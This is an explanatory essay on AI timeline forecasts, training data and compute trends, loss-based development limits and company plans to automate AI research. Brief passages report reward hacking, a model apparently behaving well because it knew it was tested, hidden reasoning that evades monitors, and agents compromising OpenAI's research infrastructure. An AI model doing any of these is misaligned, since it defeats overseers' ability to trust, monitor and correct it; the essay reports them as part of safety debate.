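| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Newspapers reported in January 2026 that the team had delayed its forecast from 2027 to 2034. The reports compared the team's earlier most likely year with the new model's date for superintelligence, a later milestone. Several newspapers also attributed the results then shown on the model's website to Kokotajlo, although they were based on Lifland's assumptions. Kokotajlo's own median forecast for AGI had moved by less than three years since the scenario appeared.

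The forecasts then reversed direction and moved earlier. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. An AI company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to program. Both men had shortened their estimates of the horizon's doubling time, Kokotajlo to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo had also been so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he cut the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. With a doubling time of four months, that change alone makes his forecast about six months earlier.

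Nobody knows what the required horizon is, so in August the team added two methods. One extrapolated how much AI speeds up programming, and the other used the revenue of AI companies. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same answer and took this as some reason for more confidence.

Less than three months later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) changed the forecast. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI was speeding up progress 1.7 times, which would put the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Their model had given a speedup that large less than a 4% chance of happening by November, even with Kokotajlo's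 assumptions, the most aggressive on the team.

All the authors now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. Kokotajlo had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Their estimates of the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. They used several methods to reach these figures. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement gives July or September 2027, and extending staff reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their model that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, the median was February 2027.

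Several of these results use Anthropic data from the same few months, so they are less independent than they look. METR also thought the overall pace could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale, a twofold pace implies an AI contribution of 2<sup>0.8</sup>, or about 1.7, but a pace of 1.3 implies only about 1.2, which would be much less surprising. Outsiders can't narrow this range, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lifland and colleagues wrote the update quickly and warned that it might contain modelling errors, though they doubted these would change the main conclusion.

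Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, agrees with the direction of the change but not its size. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks people who changed their minds because of METR's report should have done so months earlier, when the companies were already describing the same acceleration. His estimate seems safer. The METR report is real evidence, but the authors' medians have moved later for a year and then earlier for a year. The latest change is the largest and depends on the evidence that is hardest to check.

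In July 2026 the same group, AI Futures Project, published the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, introducing it as "the least bad plan we currently know of". It sets out what the group thinks governments and companies should do, including an international agreement to control the pace of AI development. *AI 2027* was meant to predict what would happen and stated that it was not a recommendation, so the year in the new title is not another revision of that forecast.

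## Whether data, computing power and algorithms have kept pace, 2024 to 2026

Most recent forecasters assume that developers will keep finding more training data, more computing power and better algorithms. Sarma and colleagues think that trends in computing power and investment are useful for forecasting, because they follow from the economics of hardware and from money that companies have put at risk. Between 2024 and 2026, data held developers back less than many had feared, and chip supply grew quickly. But algorithms improved so fast that the size of a training run stopped being a good guide to the model's abilities.

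### The stock of human text

In *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated when language models would use up the public text that people have written. They first expected high-quality text, such as books and news articles, to run out before 2026. By the time they revised the paper in 2024, other researchers had shown that well-filtered web pages could train a model at least as well as hand-picked sources, so they counted usable text from the whole indexed web.

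The revised estimate has four steps:

1. Google's index contains about 250 billion web pages, though the true number could be anywhere from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.
2. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. After allowing for the uncertainty in each number, this gives about 510 trillion tokens.
3. Only 10–40% of this text is good enough to train on.
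4. Developers can train on the same text more than once, which is worth having perhaps three to five times as much of it.

If a fifth of the 510 trillion tokens is usable and training on it repeatedly makes it as useful as four times as much text, the effective stock is about 400 trillion tokens, close to the paper's own figure. The largest known training sets in 2024 had 10–15 trillion tokens and were growing 2.4-fold a year. On these trends, developers would use up the stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028, with a training run of about 5 × 10<sup>28</sup> operations. That would happen about a year earlier if they trained smaller models on extra text, as many do because small models are cheaper to run.

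Demand at first grew as projected. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and a year later Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion, 2.4 times as many. Leading American companies rarely publish such figures, but the paper's formula gives a rough estimate. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations with the usual 20 tokens per parameter needs about 18 trillion tokens, or 41 trillion with the extra text that Villalobos and colleagues consider typical. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer operations than that. On these assumptions, each of those models used at most a tenth of the effective stock, so the limit is further away than the 2024 forecast might suggest.

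### What has eased the limit

The simplest remedy for a shortage of training text is to repeat it. In 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that a developer could make up for losing as much as 75% of the text by repeating what was left or adding computer code. But the model learns less from each further pass over the same text.

Developers can also use models to write new training text. By early 2024 OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day, or about 36 trillion a year. That is plenty of text, but its quality is a problem. A model trained repeatedly on the output of models gradually loses the rarer kinds of human writing, and its text becomes uniform and unrealistic. Mixing in human text reduces the problem.

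This kind of data works best where a program can check it, as with the proofs that AlphaProof generated. Its supply depends mainly on compute and having enough problems of the right difficulty. Villalobos and colleagues already considered the method promising for mathematics, programming and games, and the proofs of 2026 suggest they were right.

Training by reward helps least in work that nobody can check quickly. A business strategy, for example, may take years to produce results, and those results also depend on many other things. Turing's point about rewards also applies, since a mark of "right" or "wrong" gives only one bit of information about an attempt that may run to thousands of tokens. If each attempt also takes a year, a model will learn very little.

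Other sources of text are not very promising. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that using private messages and closed social media would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half, and would gravely violate users' privacy. Ten million people typing for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, but would cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Data is therefore a small obstacle for a roadmap that relies on progress in mathematics and software, but a larger one for a roadmap that aims for AI able to do most paid work.

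### Power, chips and latency

In August 2024, Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI examined whether the largest training runs could keep growing about fourfold a year. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, they estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow by 2030. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

| Constraint | Largest run possible by 2030 (operations) |
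|---|---|
| Power at a single site (1–5 gigawatts) | 10<sup>28</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> |
| Power across many American sites (2–45 gigawatts) | 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>30</sup> |
| Chip production | 10<sup>29</sup> to 5 × 10<sup>30</sup> |
| Data, including images and video | 6 × 10<sup>28</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>32</sup> |
| Latency | 3 × 10<sup>30</sup> to 10<sup>32</sup> |

Latency is the least familiar of these constraints. Chips train a model in rounds, processing a batch of text and adjusting the weights before starting the next batch. Each round takes a minimum time because signals have to pass through every layer of the network and between chips. Developers can reduce the number of rounds by using larger batches, but beyond a certain size, enlarging them further barely helps. This limits how many operations a run can complete in a few months, however many chips the company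 owns.

Sevilla and colleagues concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by 2030. They found that the supply of electricity was the tightest constraint.

Companies have since been building on the scale this requires. In July 2025 Meta announced a site in Louisiana that it planned to expand to 5 gigawatts, the top of Epoch's range for a single site. The world's data centres used an average of about 47 gigawatts in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency. In early 2026 Amazon, Alphabet and Meta said they expected combined capital spending of roughly $500 billion that year, much of it for AI. By comparison, Epoch estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI together bring in revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year.

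Chip supply has grown more slowly than the fourfold trend. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. One developer's compute can still grow faster if it takes a larger share of the world's total. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using 10–15% of the world's AI compute for all purposes, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. If OpenAI's compute grew fourfold a year and the world's grew 2.5-fold, OpenAI's share would rise by a factor of 1.6 each year, from 12.5% to about 50% at the end of 2028 and 80% a year later. So the fourfold trend could last a few more years, but not through the 2030s unless chip production speeds up.

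Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that developers spend much of this compute on experiments to find the best training methods. Most of it has not gone into ever larger training runs. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, says there that a company wants to be sure of its algorithms before it commits to a long and costly run. Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, illustrates the risk. Epoch AI estimated that it took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, almost exactly on the fourfold trend from GPT-4, yet it wasn't markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

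### Measuring better algorithms

Effective compute is raw compute multiplied by an efficiency factor. If a new method gives the same result with half the operations, the factor doubles. Nobody can observe this factor directly, so researchers infer it by comparing models from different years.

Anson Ho and colleagues did this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025). They first needed a common scale, because the older benchmarks had saturated. They gave each model a capability *c* and each benchmark a difficulty *d*, and assumed that

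expected score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−k(c − d)</sup>)

where k is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Many models have taken several benchmarks, so a computer can estimate all the numbers together and link old tests to new ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same method, and Anthropic has an internal version called AECI.

They could then separate the effect of compute from that of time. Suppose that ten times as much compute raises a model's capability score by 10 points, and that models released a year later score 7.8 points higher with the same compute. A year of better methods then has the same effect as multiplying compute by 10<sup>0.78</sup>, or about 6. Their actual estimate was also about sixfold a year.

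This rate is twice the threefold rate that Crox used to correct Cotra's model. A 2024 study also led by Ho measured loss instead of benchmark scores and found a rate of about 2.5-fold, with a range from 1.3 to 6. Part of the difference arises because benchmark scores reflect post-training, while a base model's loss does not.

Any such figure could mislead for two reasons. First, a small model trained on text written by a much larger one looks very efficient because nobody counts the larger model's compute. Second, the gains may depend on scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues argued in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that the most important improvements helped large models far more than small ones. If they are right, algorithmic progress would slow down without growth in compute, and forecasters can't simply multiply the two trends.

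### The slowdown that people feared in 2024

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. A month later Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the NeurIPS conference that pre-training as people knew it would end, because there is only one internet to train on. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and many users found it disappointing for its price.

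Meanwhile, OpenAI had begun training models to reason. It took an existing base model and rewarded it for reaching correct answers after a long chain of written steps. The table shows that this had little to do with pre-training. Its figures come from the technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), which took them from charts that OpenAI and Anthropic published.

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability (AECI) |
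|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a clearly better base model but still scores 12 points below o3. The pessimists were largely right that pre-training had stalled at OpenAI, but wrong that this would stop progress. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the company's base models hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except for the larger GPT-4.5.

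Overall progress sped up. Epoch AI found an acceleration in three of four measures of capability around the time reasoning models appeared. The exception was based on WeirdML V2, a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers had not been training models for that kind of task.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread still active in late 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist (2024) separates the trend in capability scores by company. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company seems to have sped up once and then improved steadily at the new rate. If so, Anthropic went through the same change later than OpenAI and did not enter a new phase of ever faster progress. That would weaken the case for some forecasts revised in November 2026.

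### The fall in loss in 2026

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November 2026, gives previously secret figures for the loss of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5, measured on part of the company's code that it had kept out of training. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that a model's intelligence comes mainly from training it to predict a very large body of data, and that developers' other methods mostly harness that intelligence.

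Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* how to calculate a model's loss, or log-perplexity, on a test text. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct tokens. If those probabilities are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8 in a three-token text, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, so the loss is 0.77. Perplexity is e<sup>0.77</sup>, or about 2.2.

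GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 0.761 and an unreleased model 0.732. The typical (geometric mean) probability assigned to the correct token therefore rose from 37% to 40%, then to 47% and 48%.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports two straight lines that METR fitted to the data. The loss falls by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Under scaling laws, steady growth in effective compute should instead make the loss fall more slowly over time, since each tenfold increase should reduce it by less than the one before.

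Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that the shape of the graph is partly an artefact of measurement, because the test text is code and developers have put more code into their training data in recent years. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the graph, but notes that the test set is small and that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the loss of 19 models with freely available weights on code, web pages and miscellaneous text. His results hardly depended on which type of text he used, which offers some reassurance about using code as the test text.

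A more serious doubt concerns the baseline, because the steep line may largely show OpenAI catching up. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the company had failed to scale up pre-training for two years and then solved its problems. Greg Brockman had described its model of about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Over the four years from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by an average of 0.057 a year, well above the old rate but only about a third of the new one.

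Anthropic's figures, which 机器之心 also gives, fit gw's explanation fairly well. Anthropic uses different test text, so only the changes in loss can be compared with OpenAI's. Its loss fell from 0.313 in March 2023 to 0.250 in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. Since then it has fallen about twice as fast if measured to the company's best internal model (0.225), or about one and a half times as fast if measured to its best released model (0.237). Pre-training is clearly improving again at both companies, but a sevenfold acceleration is probably specific to OpenAI.

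Capability scores have not accelerated to the same extent, as METR pointed out. In December, METR researchers suggested that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Loss measures one guess at a time, whereas most capability tests let a model write thousands of tokens before it answers. The guesses of a company's models could therefore improve faster while the benefit of longer reasoning grows more slowly, and the two trends would partly cancel out. This is still a hypothesis, from a research note that METR reviewed less thoroughly than its main reports.

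### What this does to dates based on compute

On 4 December, Anthropic replied to Pachocki with its own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, led the 2020 study of scaling laws, and Sam McCandlish co-authored it. The two disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations each, and many took far fewer. Kaplan attributes this to better algorithms, which he says have contributed most of the recent growth in capabilities.

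A roadmap that dates its milestones by raw compute would have been badly wrong. If the largest runs had kept growing fourfold a year from GPT-4, they would have reached nearly 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations by the end of 2026. *AI 2027* gave its fictional Agent-1 about that much in late 2025. Anthropic got close to the abilities in the story with at most a fortieth of that compute. Sixfold annual gains in efficiency are large enough to explain the difference. A model that needed 10<sup>28</sup> operations with the methods of late 2023 would need only 10<sup>28</sup> / 6<sup>3</sup>, or about 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, three years later.

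Forecasters who count effective compute, as Cotra and Aschenbrenner did, can accommodate the change. Aschenbrenner expected compute and algorithms to contribute about half an order of magnitude each per year. If algorithms alone contribute 0.78 orders of magnitude per year and the size of the run doesn't grow at all, the total is still more than three quarters of what he expected. But his forecast then depends almost entirely on a rate that researchers estimate from the capabilities of finished models. An analyst who estimates effective compute this way and then uses it to predict the capabilities of future models is mostly extrapolating from past capabilities.

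Compute still matters, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A roadmap would do better to track a company's total compute than the size of its largest run, although a research budget predicts better algorithms much less reliably than the number of training operations predicts a model's loss. California and New York both use 10<sup>26</sup> operations to define a frontier model, but Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding that number. Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> since June 2026.

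Loss avoids some of these difficulties because it measures a result, but it has to be translated into abilities. Pachocki wrote that a model with a loss of about 0.76 had begun to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and that he expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Starting from the loss of its internal model, OpenAI would enter this range in early 2027 at METR's new rate and in spring 2028 at the old one. The date is easy to check, but it is harder to judge whether capabilities are "transformative", and nobody seems to have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

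### Perplexity as a speed limit

Pachocki published the figures partly to propose a way of slowing down. AI companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and each would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models reached a stated milestone. This amounts to a roadmap in which companies must meet a condition before starting each stage. A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made the political case in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes the plan as agreed limits with safeguards before each step up.

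Loss has advantages for this purpose. It reduces a broad range of abilities to one number and doesn't saturate as benchmarks do. It may also give warning of abilities nobody has thought to test. And a company can measure it before reinforcement learning, the phase in which dangerous behaviour may first appear.

Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool, but raises three objections to using it as a limit. The first is that loss doesn't measure anything reinforcement learning adds. A limit set at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had the same loss, 0.279, while their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

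Ivanov roughly estimates this gap. Among open models with the same perplexity, capability rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open models overall. A limit on perplexity would therefore leave about 52% of the progress untouched, so it could at most halve the pace. The true effect might be smaller, because a company that could no longer improve its base models would put more effort into other improvements. Ivanov adds that halving the pace might still be worthwhile.

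Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily make their loss look worse, for instance by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of a run or by adding a second training objective. Customers wouldn't mind, because they never see the loss. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could be as capable as any other. By contrast, a company that wanted a lower score on a capability index would have to sell a worse product or lie about the result.

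The third objection is the most important for safety. If companies can't improve pre-training, they will apply more reinforcement learning to smaller base models, and Kaplan thinks this is more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and a badly designed reward in just one can teach a model to chase scores or behave worse in other ways. Kaplan compares four recent Claude models that had the same post-training. The average score for misaligned behaviour in automated tests fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2.

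This evidence is thin because it covers only four models. Kaplan also acknowledges that Fable 5.2 was the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, so it may have behaved well for that reason. Lower loss also brings a risk, because models with lower loss can do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan replies that the models used as monitors will improve as well. His first two objections are stronger, and are enough to show that loss shouldn't be the only limit.

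Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with capability scores after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Both companies have promised to admit independent evaluators who could test unreleased models from the inside. Pachocki's proposal already allows for other measurements, so the two plans are closer than they appear in the public argument. For both plans, the measure most relevant to runaway progress, the speed-up of AI research, is also the least precise. A limit of twice the historical pace, for example, would fall in the middle of METR's range for Anthropic in October.

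## Company plans to automate AI research, 2025 to 2026

Since 2025, several companies have based their plans on using AI to speed up AI research, though companies can't yet measure precisely how large the speedup is. They intend to build a system that can do AI research, run a great many copies of it, and have the copies work out the remaining steps to general AI. Clune had similarly suggested in 2019 that algorithms could find the missing pieces of general AI, instead of people discovering them one at a time.

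AI research is attractive to automate because it is a single profession, most of it happens on computers, and AI companies already have the code, the records of past experiments and the experts to judge the results. A company that automates it gains a better way to make its next model, in addition to the product it would get from automating another job. The Information calls such a system a long-standing "holy grail" for companies like OpenAI. In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that progress would accelerate if AI let people do "a decade's worth of research in a year, or a month" (Fortune, 2025). He called the help researchers were already getting from AI a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", because AI was not yet rewriting its own code unaided.

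A company that plans to automate AI research can also leave a lot out of its roadmap. LeCun and Sutton named the abilities they thought were missing, so outsiders could check whether language models acquired them. The company doesn't have to name any, because it can leave the problems it doesn't know how to solve to the automated researcher. It only has to say when it expects to have built one.

### OpenAI's intern and researcher

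On an OpenAI livestream in October 2025, Pachocki said the company planned to have a system with the abilities of a "research intern" by September 2026 and a fully autonomous AI researcher, able to run its own projects, by March 2028, according to The Decoder. Altman said OpenAI might completely fail to meet these goals. The roadmap was still better than the company's five levels of 2024, which had no dates.

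OpenAI has since described the 2028 system more modestly. In June 2026 it named three goals, which TechRadar lists as building an automated AI researcher, accelerating the economy and giving everyone on Earth a personal AGI. On the first goal, OpenAI wrote that by March 2028 AI systems might do "a significant fraction of our research" alongside its own staff. A system that does half of the research with people is much easier to build than one that runs projects alone. By September OpenAI was describing a researcher that works under human supervision.

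The change may reflect caution as much as doubt, since advertising a researcher that works without people would conflict with OpenAI's promise to keep people in control. Pachocki doesn't expect AI to be "as smart as people in all ways" by 2028 either, according to *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, a summary of an interview with him, but he thinks it can transform the world without that. OpenAI could therefore reach its 2028 milestone before it has AGI by most definitions.

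### What the agents did in 2026

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had its AI research intern, and published the evidence in *Research acceleration* (2026). Before June its agents had run for fewer hours in total than its staff worked, but by mid-August they were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. This measures only how long the agents ran, so a night spent on a bad idea counts as much as a night that produces a good one.

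OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by phase of research, from deciding what to work on through building and running experiments to communicating the results. Every category had grown since January, but high-level planning was still a tiny share. Agents were especially good at fixing broken infrastructure. Several teams that held office hours to help researchers with their experiments saw attendance fall, and one of them ended the sessions to work on other improvements. Researchers were running more experiments than ever, but they also had much more compute.

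OpenAI estimated success rates by having an AI classifier judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, excluding tasks with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But a researcher had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

In November OpenAI published a second report, *The jagged frontier*, with a revised method that counted only tasks completed without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results:

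| Time the task would take a person | Unaided success, March 2026 | Unaided success, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These rates can rise because the agents have improved or because the researchers have learned which tasks to give them, and OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't separate the two. The rates could also understate the agents' improvement if researchers grew more confident and began to hand over harder work.

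Success rates varied widely by task. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes an open model for mathematics and web search, reports similar unevenness using a different method. Nine of the model's developers rated how independently AI had worked on 11 kinds of task, on a scale from 1 to 5. Experiments and deployment reached level 4, while the design of the model's architecture and learning algorithm stayed around level 2. Deployment was therefore near the top of these ratings, although serving code had the lowest success rate in the earlier figures. A small team probably needs much simpler serving code than a company with hundreds of millions of users.

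The November report also covers research ideas. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), researchers complained of "AI slop" and of the agents' poor research judgement. They credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they had discussed, but said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights about pre-training for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

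In October the median researcher's agents would have cost $2,400 a day at list prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days. At the 90th percentile, they would have cost $23,000 a day. Mink points out in *OpenAI’s research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage* that companies with large computing budgets and early access to their own models could use both to extend their lead.

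### Whether the intern has arrived

By OpenAI's definition, a research intern is a system that works under people's direction on clearly specified pieces of research, some of them big enough to keep an experienced scientist busy for several days. Gear Live (2026) observes that the company set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and assessed its own performance.

On a generous reading of the definition, OpenAI passed. Human interns also need correction and aren't expected to finish everything, so a success rate below 50% doesn't rule the agents out. But the most demanding part of the definition is tasks of a few days, and the success rates OpenAI emphasised only cover tasks that take a human up to eight hours. In October, a month after the deadline, agents working without help failed at about two thirds of the four-to-eight-hour tasks, and longer tasks are presumably harder.

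METR's estimate that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks of about a working week is better evidence because an outside group made it. But it comes mostly from tasks with clear instructions, which are the only kind that OpenAI's September definition covers. OpenAI probably met that definition. It is less clear whether it met the description in the summary of Pachocki's interview, in which the intern would tackle such tasks independently. OpenAI could have avoided the argument by choosing a set of multi-day tasks in October 2025, fixing a pass mark and asking outsiders to do the scoring.

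### A pause in training

OpenAI reached this milestone despite an interruption that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating compute. In July 2026 it discovered that its own agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The incident also involved Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. On 20 July OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that its models used to run code during training. It then paused for two weeks reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release.

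On 7 August OpenAI restricted Astra to more secure systems because of preliminary evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in these training workloads fell by a further 59%. Researchers moved about 85% of the freed computing power to other models.

A two-week safety pause is short in a plan that covers almost two and a half years, but roadmaps seldom include such pauses. Most assume that developers go as fast as their money, chips and ideas allow. *AI 2027* is a partial exception, since the leading company slows down in one of its two endings. The length of a safety pause depends on what goes wrong and how the company responds, and there is no trend line for either. Pausing one model doesn't stop the research, because the chips are too valuable to leave idle.

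OpenAI may face a longer stop near the end of its plan. Its safety policy puts fully automated AI research at a threshold called Critical, according to The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026). One sign of reaching it would be a series of model generations that each take a fifth as long as equivalent progress took in 2024. At that point the policy requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The fully autonomous researcher that Pachocki announced in 2025 would probably trigger this rule, but a system that does only a "significant fraction" of the research might not.

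### Two ways to measure the handover

OpenAI's milestones do not specify how much work people would still do. Cotra (2026) proposes in *Six milestones for AI automation* to measure this by asking what would happen to a field if all the people in it stopped working.

| Milestone | Effect of removing all the people |
|---|---|
| Adequacy | Output falls drastically, but the machines still make some progress |
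| Parity | Output falls by less than it would if the AI systems were removed instead |
| Supremacy | Output rises, because people were only getting in the way |

Farmers would lose well over 90% of their yields without machines, but farming has not reached adequacy because the tractors would stand idle without people. Chess has reached supremacy. Cotra applies the three tests to both AI research and AI production, which gives six milestones. AI production covers chip factories, power stations and everything else needed to make and run AI. Separating it from research is useful because a company could automate all its research and still depend on construction workers.

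In April 2026 Cotra thought AI research had not yet reached adequacy. She expected agents to get "catastrophically stuck" within weeks if they had to carry on alone. But she wouldn't have been very surprised to learn that they had already reached adequacy, and she expected them to do so within a couple of years and to reach parity perhaps a couple of years later.

Her definitions are much more exact than OpenAI's but much harder to test, because no company will send all its researchers home for six months to find out whether it has reached adequacy. The definitions also show why the number of hours that agents work can be a misleading measure of automation. Agents could do 95% of the work in a laboratory and still fall short of adequacy if they couldn't choose the next project.

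In September, 35 Chinese researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Lab and elsewhere published a different scale in *The Last AI Built by Humans*. Its five levels depend on who makes the decisions. At Level 1, AI carries out improvements that people have designed. At Level 2, it finds its own weaknesses and decides how to fix them. At Levels 3 and 4, it takes over decisions about what to learn next and how to adapt after release. At Level 5, it can redesign the improvement process itself.

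The researchers sorted 491 papers by level, according to The Rundown AI. About three quarters were at Levels 1 and 2, but 5.9%, or about 29 papers, were already at Level 5, the top level. The top level is therefore not as distant as a roadmap usually implies. A program in a small experiment can redesign its own method of improvement without getting much better at anything, and nobody has yet shown lasting gains over successive generations of models.

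Level 5 also allows people to set the objectives, protect the tests and veto a release. A system at Level 5 could fail Cotra's test of adequacy, and a system could pass that test while people still decided what each new model should learn. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a roadmap with seven milestones, likewise separates what improves from who drives the improvement. It also distinguishes between systems that get better at one task, systems whose gains last, and systems that improve their ability to improve.

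### When faster research leads to faster research

None of these scales predicts how quickly one stage would lead to the next. Forecasters usually answer that with a model from the economics of research, which Davidson adapted to AI in 2023. In its simplest form it is

dA/dt = θ · A<sup>1−β</sup> · R<sup>λ</sup>

- **A** is the quality of AI software, meaning the efficiency factor in effective compute.
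- **dA/dt** is the speed at which A rises.
- **R** is research effort, from people or AI systems.
- **λ** (lambda) describes how well extra effort adds up. If λ is 1, twice the effort gives twice the speed. It is usually lower, because researchers duplicate each other's work.
- **β** (beta) describes how much harder improvements become to find as the software gets better.
- **θ** (theta) is a constant that sets the overall pace.

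Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, θR<sup>λ</sup>/A<sup>β</sup>. This rate rises with research effort, R, but falls as A grows because further progress becomes harder. When people do all the research, a company has to keep hiring just to hold the rate steady.

If AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed, doubling A lets the company run twice as many equally capable AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A<sup>λ−β</sup>. If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, and each doubling of A takes less time than the last.

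If, for illustration, λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, each doubling takes 19% less time than the one before. If the first takes a year, all later doublings fit within the next four years and four months, however many there are. If the values are swapped, each doubling takes 23% longer than the last, and progress slows down even though AI does all the work. Researchers have tried to estimate the ratio of λ to β from past progress in software, and their results fall on both sides of 1.

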